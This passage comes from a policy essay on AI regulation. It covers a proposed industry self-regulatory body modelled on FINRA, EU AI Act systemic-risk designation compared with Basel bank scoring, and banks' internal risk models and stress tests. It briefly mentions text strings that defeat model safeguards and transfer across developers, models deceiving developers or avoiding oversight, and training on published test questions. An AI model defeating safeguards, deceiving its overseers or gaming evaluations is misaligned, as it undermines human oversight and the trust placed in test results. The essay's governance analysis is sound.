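No agency would be independent of the president, however. By Gadinis's count, only the Federal Reserve has remained outside presidential control since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence. Governors with no material business ties to the industry would outnumber industry governors by two or three (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry). They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Member companies would jointly elect the industry governors, whereas the April version gave each company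 its own seat.

A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. This gives the companies power beyond their share of the seats. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any candidate who seemed too strict. The independents could block candidates too, but a long vacancy would hurt them more, because two empty independent seats would end their majority.

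The SRO would draft rules, which would need the agency's approval. Thomas expects that an SRO left alone would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. The agency could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Companies would generally prefer to draft the rules themselves, so the threat of an agency rule might be enough to get an adequate response.

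Examiners would audit how members choose training data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety evaluations. If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would try to settle the matter before holding a formal hearing. The company could appeal to the board, the agency and a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency. Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined.

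The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If they sold $300 billion of computing in a year, an illustrative figure, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million, three times the pay of 100 examiners at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American servers, and no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. But Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so Congress would have to put a price on computing that a company never sells.

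| | FINRA | Thomas's design | Planned Standards Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Federal law | New federal law | Agreement among companies |
| Members | Nearly all brokers who serve the public | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations | Undecided, beyond the three founders |
| Who approves the rules | SEC | An agency built around CAISI | No government agency |
| Funding | Fees from members | A levy on computing power | Not announced |
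| Heaviest penalties | Expulsion | Large fines and suspension of models, both by the agency | Not announced |

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same money, salaries and speed as an SRO. Congress has never done so, but it has created several SROs, including those for futures trading and the electricity grid. Until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed standards CAISI had approved.

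### Capture and the credit-rating parallel

Companies that pay for their own regulator may get a lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that packaged home loans into bonds chose and paid the agency that rated them, and could go to a competitor if it expected a poor rating. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

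A compulsory SRO would prevent developers from shopping around in this way. The parallel fits the FRONTIER Act better, since that bill would have developers hire private verifiers. But Nasdaq's dealers could not choose another regulator either, and theirs still failed to police them. The dealers all profited from its leniency, and AI developers might all profit from undemanding tests.

A majority of independent governors helps only while they remain independent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. They propose paying for the work of defining "safe" and "tested" entirely with money from outside the industry, and spending the companies' money on shared testing equipment. This seems wise because writing a standard costs far less than testing models against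 it, so the public or a charity could afford to fund the writing.

Members might also write rules that hurt their competitors. In September the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Axios notes that these companies already have the lawyers and security staff to handle a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep few companies out. That is probably right for companies at the frontier, but smaller companies could still be at a disadvantage if customers start asking for the SRO's certificate, even though the law does not require one.

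### A dozen members

If FINRA expels one of its 3,000 firms, the firm's customers can find another broker without much trouble. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. Expelling one could take away a product that millions of people use, and the other members would know that the SRO was reluctant to do it. Members who meet constantly may also be lenient with each other in the hope of receiving leniency later.

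Thomas answers that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands. The fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among FINRA's many members, but OpenAI would be hard to overlook. A self-regulatory body with few members would still need strong whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence on self-regulation by small groups. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with major safety improvements, largely because each utility knew that an accident at another company's plant could ruin them all. But for years the institute failed to reform Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania. Real change came only after the government shut the plant in 1987 because its operators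 had been sleeping on duty. Most of the utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and have much more reason to keep a useful discovery to themselves.

### Secret results and unsettled tests

Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examiners have never turned up findings that were themselves valuable to national security. A test of a frontier model, however, might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could become an intelligence agency without the legal protections if it worked too closely with the existing ones, but it might leave the models' most dangerous abilities unexamined if it kept too far away.

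One answer is for CAISI or another government agency to run the classified tests, while the SRO checks security, record-keeping and whether a company followed its own procedures. Some overlap would remain, because the board might have to decide whether to block a release based on a secret result. Its members would need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw, so a president who could not dismiss a governor could still make that governor far less effective by having the clearance withdrawn. The developer would also need a way to challenge evidence it might not be allowed to see, perhaps through a lawyer with a clearance.

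The tests are also unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues observe that models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, that published results often omit their margin of error, and that a certificate can go out of date when a system changes. FINRA had an easier job because it could check yes-or-no facts, such as whether a broker kept a customer's money in a separate account.

An SRO could at least replace a bad test quickly. Thomas would let test updates take effect immediately and let the agency reverse them later, as happens with FINRA's minor rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* makes a similar argument for an industry-funded body, which would not have to wait for Congress to fund testing equipment. Speed helps when researchers know what to measure, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about whether a model is safe. Until researchers agree, the SRO could reasonably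 require procedures such as a minimum testing period and access for outside testers, without certifying that any model is safe.

### The limits on delegating public power

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. Private bodies can therefore help regulate an industry, but a public official has to be in charge.

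Courts have since argued about how much control the official needs. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body Congress had created two years earlier, because the Federal Trade Commission could not rewrite its rules. Congress promptly gave the commission that power. Thomas would also let the AI agency edit the SRO's rules, but only on subjects listed in the statute and only if it gave reasons a court could review.

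The most relevant case for enforcement is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track process. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not stop FINRA from continuing its proceedings. But it affects expulsion, the penalty that gives FINRA most of its power, and an AI body that could keep a company's model off the market would invite the same challenge.

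According to the Cato Institute post, a court may find the arrangement unconstitutional if the agency supervises the SRO loosely, but close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The law scholar Kevin Frazier takes a similar position in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government's lack of expertise is a serious argument for delegating power to private experts, but warns that supporters of self-regulation may underestimate its past failures and the constitutional barriers.

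Thomas's design deals with much of the legal problem, because the agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and handle the heaviest penalties. The remaining difficulty is whether a developer can go ahead while its appeal is pending. Alpine could keep trading while the SEC considered its case. An AI agency could similarly let a developer run a closed model under extra monitoring, and have it withdrawn if the developer lost. If the dispute is about publishing weights, the agency has to make the developer wait, because it cannot undo the release. The developer could lose most of its lead over competitors in a wait of several months, so Congress would need to set short deadlines for review.

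### Several bodies, or public rules first

The Cato post proposes several specialised private bodies rather than one powerful SRO. Each would answer to an agency that already knows its subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing. The private bodies could test and audit models, but a federal agency would either make any decision to punish a company or block a release, or promptly review it before it took effect.

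This would make the constitutional question easier, and biologists would probably write better biological tests than a general regulator. But a general-purpose model might need approval from every body, which would multiply the paperwork and divide scarce experts among them. Some risks would also not clearly belong to any body. A model deceiving its developers, for example, is neither a cybersecurity risk nor a biological one. The post also proposes that evaluators compete, which could bring back the problem with credit ratings if developers could choose the most lenient one. It acknowledges this danger and relies on CAISI's minimum standards to limit it.

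Gadinis would give government a more distant role. An independent board would write safety standards, and auditors would check whether companies followed them. The proposal is modelled on international accounting, where professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973 that operated as a club for 25 years. In 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules without reform, a new board took over whose full-time members had to give up their ties to their firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis presents an independent board as a way to protect AI standards from presidents, but the accounting board also needed governments. The SEC's refusal forced the reform, and companies use the standards largely because regulators require them to.

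Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. The regulation of brokers supports this view, since federal securities law applies to them whatever FINRA decides, and the SEC can take its own action against them. An AI company that left the planned Standards Authority would not be subject to any comparable federal safety law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* likewise supports accepting the companies' offer of standards but argues that the standards should be enforceable and serve the public interest.

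### Expulsion and open weights

An expelled broker loses access to customers, but a publisher of model weights can reach the public without anyone's permission. If Developer A joined the SRO and then published a new model without passing the tests, expelling A, like revoking its licence, would leave the weights in circulation. A foreign developer with no American business could ignore the SRO from the start.

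Even brokers sometimes avoid FINRA's oversight. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that people who left the brokerage industry after serious misconduct often continued to sell financial services as investment advisers or insurance agents. They generally still needed a licence from another regulator, which at least gave officials another chance to stop them, whereas User E needs no licence to run a downloaded model at home.

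Thomas accepts that open-weight developers have no incentive to comply, and would put the duties on American companies that deploy their models. A public register would list the models that had passed. The deploying companies would answer to the agency and have no role in the SRO. Open-weight developers below the threshold would have no vote either, although their customers would have to follow the agency's rules.

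Another approach is to attract members with benefits, as the early NASD did by offering brokers discounts before Congress forced them to join. An AI body could offer certification that makes a model easier to sell to government agencies and banks. If Bank D insisted on a certified model, Firm B would have a reason to build on one, and A would have a reason to get its model certified before publishing it. This might work well for companies that want respectable customers, but it would not influence a developer who gives a model away to people who want it because it has no safeguards.

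## Designating systemically important models and firms

Because supervisors cannot watch every firm equally closely, bank regulators publish a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage and require them to hold extra capital. The EU's AI Act has a similarly named category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but it uses a different test, and an open-weight model that thousands of companies depend on could fall outside it.

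### How trouble spreads through the financial system

INSEAD Knowledge describes systemic risk in finance as the risk that a shock to one part of the system, such as a bank, will spread and endanger the whole system. The simplest route is direct exposure. If a bank fails while owing another bank $5 billion, the second bank may lose so much that it cannot pay a third bank.

Fire sales spread losses between firms that have never dealt with each other. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $90 million of debt and $10 million of its own money. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund has $95 million of bonds and $5 million of its own money. To restore its original ten-to-one ratio of bonds to its own money, it has to sell $45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it holds. Those sales push the price down further, which may force other owners of the bonds to sell too.

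Many firms that hold similar assets can lose money at once, even if nobody is forced to sell. In 2007 banks in several countries turned out to own similar American mortgage bonds. In a run, depositors or lenders withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. This can cause a bank to fail even if its loans are sound, because it cannot turn them into cash quickly.

A bank may also provide a service that nobody else can take over. In 1985 the Bank of New York handled a large share of trading in US government bonds. That November, a software fault stopped it from passing on securities it had already paid for. The Federal Reserve had to lend it more than $20 billion overnight, although the bank had made no bad loans.

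### How regulators score a bank

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* turns these ideas into a number. Regulators collect data from the world's 75 largest banks and a few others, and calculate each bank's share of several activities:

Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

They combine the indicators into five categories and average them. The last column gives the scores of an invented bank.

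| Category | What it measures | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and securities | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on, and debts to, people in other countries | 350 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on, and debts to, other financial firms; securities issued | 250 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading | 700, capped at 500 |
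| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale | 200 |

The bank's size score of 300 means that it has 3% of the sample's exposures. Its overall score is:

(300 + 350 + 250 + 500 + 200) ÷ 5 = 320

Under the rules that took effect in 2021, a bank that scores above 130 is systemically important, and each band of 100 points above that is a "bucket" with its own surcharge. A score of 320 falls in the second bucket, so the bank needs extra capital worth 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). If those come to $800 billion, the surcharge is $12 billion. Without the cap on substitutability, the bank would score 360 and need 2%, or $16 billion. The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was raising the scores of dominant payment and custody banks more than it had intended. It seems odd to be lenient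 about substitutability, since the failure of a bank that nobody can replace is close to the central problem the rules address.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its latest list on 25 November 2026. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), it contains 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket. The fifth bucket is empty, and the Committee intends it to discourage banks from becoming even more systemically important.

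The method has known faults. Economists have found that some banks shrink the relevant activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The list also cannot include every bank whose failure might spread to others. Silicon Valley Bank was never on it, yet in March 2023 American officials used an emergency power reserved for systemic risk to protect all of its depositors.

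### The European category

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". These quotations come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, which marks proposed changes.

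The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* explains that the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets this condition, or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In the five-party example, Developer A's model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so it would be in the category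 only if the Commission designated it.

The provider of a model in the category must test it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Protection from theft and tampering means little once a developer has published the weights. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers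 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies still lack official technical standards for meeting those duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to its code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

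It is hard to tell how many models are in the category. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. The Act uses compute to estimate capability, but developers often keep their compute secret, so Epoch searched for models that scored as well on tests as the weakest models known to be above the threshold.

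### What changed in the borrowing

Comparing the Basel categories with the criteria in the Act shows how little of the financial concept survived.

| What the Basel Committee measures | Nearest criterion in the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Weights, data and compute, which describe the model and not how much people depend on it |
| Cross-border activity | None |
| Interconnectedness | Number of users, but not the links between them |
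| Substitutability | None |
| Complexity | Loosely, kinds of input and output, autonomy and access to tools |

The code of practice emphasises capability even more clearly. It names four systemic risks that companies must always assess, all concerning what a model can do: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, mentions a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity, but none of the designation criteria would help an official work out where it might spread.

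The bank score is also relative, while the AI threshold is fixed. The scores of all banks in the sample add up to at most 10,000, so no more than 76 banks could exceed 130, however large the industry became. The number of models above 10^25 operations has no such limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 will have passed it by the end of 2028. It also finds that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, so a fixed threshold matches that definition less well over time. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

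The consequences differ too. A bank's surcharge rises with its score, whereas a model is either in the European category or out of it.

### When many users share one model

Some AI risks closely fit the older meaning of systemic risk. Suppose each of ten banks uses its own model, and each model has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is 0.02^10, or about 10^−17. If the banks all use the same model and fail whenever it does, the chance is 2%. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases, and each bank's own validators would see the same 2% risk in both.

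A shared model may be better than the models it replaces. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) list better decisions and risk management among AI's potential benefits to finance. If the shared model had only a 1% chance of failing, the banks would have half as many failures on average. But each failure would hit all ten banks at once, so customers could not turn to one that still worked.

Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update did so much damage because many important organisations ran the software and received the update at nearly the same time, not because the software had dangerous abilities.

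Buying models from different companies protects against shared failures less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even across developers. Attacks can also carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that defeated safeguards, and many of them worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google.

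AI agents could add the cascades familiar from finance, because one agent's action becomes another's input. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two economists at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, study populations of agents built on one model. Part of their analysis uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. If each error directly causes n others on average, and n is below 1, then one initial error leads to this many in total:

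Total errors = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

When n is 0.5, the total is 2. When n is 0.9, the total is 10, and when n is 1 or more, the cascade may never die out. A small increase in how strongly agents react to one another can therefore make a cascade much larger. It is hard to estimate n for real agents before a cascade happens.

A legal shock could also spread through a shared model. The ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, points out that unsettled law on training data and liability for AI advice could become a systemic risk if an AI provider or a financial institution suffered a legal setback. If a court ordered a developer to withdraw a model, every bank that used it through the developer's service would have to replace it at once.

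The Act measures very little of this. The number of business users is a useful start, but it does not show whether they are hospitals or recipe sites, whether they could switch to another model, or whether their other suppliers also built on the current one.

### Why the Act needed its own concept

The Act's drafters had good reason not to copy the Basel method. One person with a sufficiently capable model might be able to cause a disaster even without links between companies, and a score based on interconnectedness would not measure that danger.

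Timing is another reason. Regulators can measure a bank's balance sheet every year, but testing a new model does the most good before release, when it has no users. Capability is one of the few things officials can assess by then, and training compute, despite its weaknesses, is available even earlier. Regulators also had no data on which companies depended on which models, so a Basel-style score would have been mostly guesswork.

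The word "systemic" already had a broader meaning in European law. An INSEAD Knowledge article notes that the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, applied it to the spread of illegal content and set stricter duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in Europe. The article also distinguishes a second sense of systemic risk within finance, in which trouble in one industry damages society as a whole, as happened after 2008. The AI Act's concept is closer to this second sense.

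These arguments justify a category for dangerous capabilities, but they don't justify leaving dependence unmeasured. The omission is easy to miss because financial and AI regulation both use the term "systemic risk". A finance minister could reasonably assume that the EU's systemic-risk list would include the model behind half the country's banking software. The Commission could fix this by keeping a second list, based on who uses a model and how easily they could replace it, and giving providers of the listed models duties such as warning users about flaws and helping them switch.

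### An early-warning system for laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), published in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML, is a more ambitious attempt to transfer the financial concept. Macro-prudential regulation protects the whole financial system as well as each bank. Mehta's proposal covers models that laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

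Its first layer is a system for company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators to report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was avoiding oversight, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government clearinghouse. Officials would pass each report to a standing group of specialists with a plan already in place, such as cutting a model off from a network. They would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, a warning would be triggered if the same method of defeating safeguards worked at two laboratories within one reporting period.

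The second layer sets safety requirements for each model using three measures. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 assigned to the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The second measure is hours of testing, with less weight given to hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access. The third is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

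Mehta works through an invented research agent whose training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, but the laboratory has disclosed too little to be sure, so officials use the top of each range:

(3 × 10^26) × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

This puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. Testers spent 1,680 hours on it, but these count as only 588 after weighting, below the minimum of 1,000. It also scores 0.62 for consistency, below the required 0.75. The laboratory would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing production software, add no new users or tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

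Officials would also tighten requirements for every designated laboratory when the industry's total compute-at-risk rose quickly, much as bank regulators can ask for more capital during a credit boom. They would have to respond publicly to that total but could choose how much to tighten requirements. A model that crossed a danger threshold announced in advance would face stricter controls immediately.

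Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader creates a serious problem. If a competitor releases an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy range for Mehta's example halves, its compute-at-risk falls to about 3.2 × 10^25, and it drops out of the strictest tier without becoming any safer. If every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous together, their autonomy scores would not change, so the scores would miss the kind of shared build-up the system is meant to detect. The index would still rise with compute, and Mehta would supplement it with tests of dangerous abilities, but an absolute scale for autonomy would be safer.

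The testing minimum also looks easy to meet. Under Mehta's weights, the laboratory could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, which 18 people could complete in two weeks. Mehta calls the numbers placeholders and would discount testing that repeats earlier work.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and no market price that reacts to bad news, and no central bank can rescue the system if the safeguards fail. The American agencies Mehta has in mind cannot currently require such reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. A future government could also use the reporting system to spy on laboratories or punish them. Precise-looking ratios might give false reassurance, so Mehta would test them in exercises before relying on them. The reporting layer seems the better place to start,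 because a warning about a shared flaw is useful even if nobody can calculate the ratios. Reporting would also begin to collect the data on links between laboratories that a proper score would need.

Mehta would designate the most important laboratories as "systemically important AI institutions" and apply stricter requirements to them. American experience with designating companies other than banks is mixed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators, designated four such companies in 2013 and 2014. GE Capital got rid of more than half its assets and lost the designation in 2016. The insurer MetLife defeated its designation in court that year, partly because the council had not considered the costs, and the council had released the other two companies by the end of 2018. Mehta notes that the council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal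 in 2026. GE Capital's shrinking was arguably a success, since much of the danger came from its size and borrowing, but an AI laboratory could sell half its business and still have the same dangerous model.

### An open model with no firm to designate

Every method described so far needs an organisation that can carry out the duties, such as a bank that raises capital or a provider that reports incidents. Suppose A goes bankrupt after hundreds of companies have built products on its open-weight model. The model may be more important than ever, but nobody is left to test it, warn its users or publish a correction.

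Officials would also struggle to tell how important A's model was. The Act's test of 10,000 registered business users works for a company that sells access through accounts, but people can download A's model without registering. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one company might download the model once and serve a million customers, while an automated system might download the same file thousands of times. Many companies would also be using derivative models under other names.

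The Act anticipates part of the difficulty. One of its recitals, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, states that early notice is especially valuable for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. Early notice helps only if the model is expected to meet the conditions for the category before release, so it does not help with a modest model that becomes important later because it is free and convenient.

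Open models carry different risks from closed ones. If a closed model's servers fail, all its customers lose service at once, whereas A's bankruptcy would not interrupt anyone who already had a copy of its model. But a flaw in A's weights could persist in hundreds of products, each with a different owner who might not know it contained A's model.

Software security offers a precedent. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool maintained by a small group of volunteers and built into an enormous number of companies' products. Designating the volunteers as systemically important would not have helped. The volunteers released a fix, and the US government ordered federal agencies to find and repair their own affected systems. Large technology companies had already begun paying for the maintenance of such shared software after an earlier flaw in OpenSSL,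 a free encryption tool.

A government could similarly designate a model instead of a firm. It could require banks, hospitals and other important users to record which original model their products rely on, fund a team to look for flaws in the most common models, and warn everyone on record. CAISI, which already tests models for the US government, could host the team if Congress paid for it. Repairs would be harder than for Log4j. Programmers can often fix a few lines of code without affecting the rest of a program, but retraining a model to remove one flaw can change its answers to unrelated questions. Users would therefore need to keep a tested alternative ready.

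## Risk models, stress tests and capital

The surcharge on a systemically important bank is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, so its size depends on who decides how risky those assets are. Since the late 2000s, regulators in most large economies have let big banks estimate much of this risk with their own statistical models. Economists have compared the banks' estimates with what borrowers actually did. Their results matter for AI because the leading developers also measure the danger of their own products and set the limits on it.

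### The expected loss on a loan

Banks estimate the average loss on a loan with a simple product:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank never recovers. Exposure at default is how much the borrower will owe at the time of default, which may be more than it owes today because companies in trouble tend to draw on their remaining credit.

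Suppose a furniture maker has drawn $800,000 of a $1.2 million credit line, and the bank expects it to draw half of the rest before any default. The exposure is $1 million. If the probability of default is 2% and the bank would lose 40% of what it is owed, the expected loss is:

0.02 × 0.40 × $1,000,000 = $8,000

The bank covers this with the interest it charges. Capital is for unexpected loss, since in a recession many such loans go bad together. The Basel formula asks how often similar borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. It assumes that each borrower's fortunes depend partly on its own luck and partly on a single factor that all borrowers share, roughly the state of the economy. For a company with an ordinary default probability of 2%, the formula gives about 19% in the bad year. The capital for this loan, before an adjustment for how long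 it lasts, is therefore:

(0.19 × 0.40 × $1,000,000) − $8,000 = $68,000

If the bank had estimated the ordinary probability at 1%, the same formula would have given a capital requirement of about $52,000. A bank that wants to lend more or pay larger dividends therefore has a reason to make optimistic estimates.

### What happened when banks used their own estimates

Under the first Basel rules, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to almost any company, however risky the borrower. Regulators tried to fix this with Basel II, which they agreed in 2004. Banks could use a table of standard risk weights or, with their supervisor's permission, calculate the weights from their own estimates of default and loss.

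Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany's move to the model-based approach. Banks moved their loans one portfolio at a time, so for several years there were loans under both the old and new approaches, often within one bank. Behn and colleagues found that the banks' internal estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the old one, yet had much lower risk weights.

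The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the figures they gave the regulator implied. This counts against the innocent explanation, that they built their models on data from calm years before the financial crisis. The rules also shifted lending toward large banks. Behn and colleagues report that these banks' capital charges fell and that they expanded at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models.

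*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates for American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower under one contract. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk, so any difference must come from the banks. Banks that were shorter of capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third, say from 9% to 12%. Honest disagreement about borrowers would not correlate so closely with banks' need for capital.

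Neither study shows that the models were useless, because a model can rank borrowers correctly even if it underestimates the risk of every one. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argue for simpler and more transparent rules, but a very simple rule would bring back the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

### Output floors and stress tests

The Basel Committee settled on a compromise in 2017. A bank may still use its own models, but under a rule called the output floor, its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's models produce $50 billion and the standard weights produce $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement with a model that understates risk, though it does not make the models more accurate.

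The Committee was stricter about operational risk, which covers fraud, system failures and lawsuits. It stopped letting banks use internal models to set capital for this risk and required a standard formula instead, because banks' methods were so complex and varied that nobody could compare the results. Operational losses resemble AI accidents much more than loan defaults do, because they are rare, varied and occasionally enormous.

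The other response was to test banks against the same hypothetical recession. In the American stress test, the Federal Reserve publishes a scenario, which in 2025 had unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by 33% and commercial property prices falling by 30%. Banks send in detailed data on their loans and other assets. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income over the next nine quarters, and finds the lowest level its capital would reach.

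A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the stress test scenario, it loses $9 billion on loans and trading and earns $4 billion from its ordinary business. That leaves $7 billion, or 7%, which is above the legal minimum of 4.5%. The Federal Reserve adds an allowance for dividends to the fall of 5 percentage points and requires the bank to hold the total as a buffer on top of the minimum.

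A stress test is limited by its choice of scenario. The main Irish banks passed a European test in July 2010, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of those banks. The severe American scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low, as they usually do in a recession, but that year they rose faster than they had in decades. A reverse stress test partly addresses this problem. The analyst assumes that the bank has failed and works backwards to find possible causes. Nagaraj and Lee think this is the most useful kind of stress test for AI agents, because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

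Banks have long complained that the Federal Reserve's stress-test models are secret. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them and to invite comments on its scenarios. That would be fairer, but banks could then choose assets that happen to do well in the models. AI testers face a worse version of this dilemma, because developers can train a model directly on published test questions, deliberately or by accident.

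### AI companies' own thresholds

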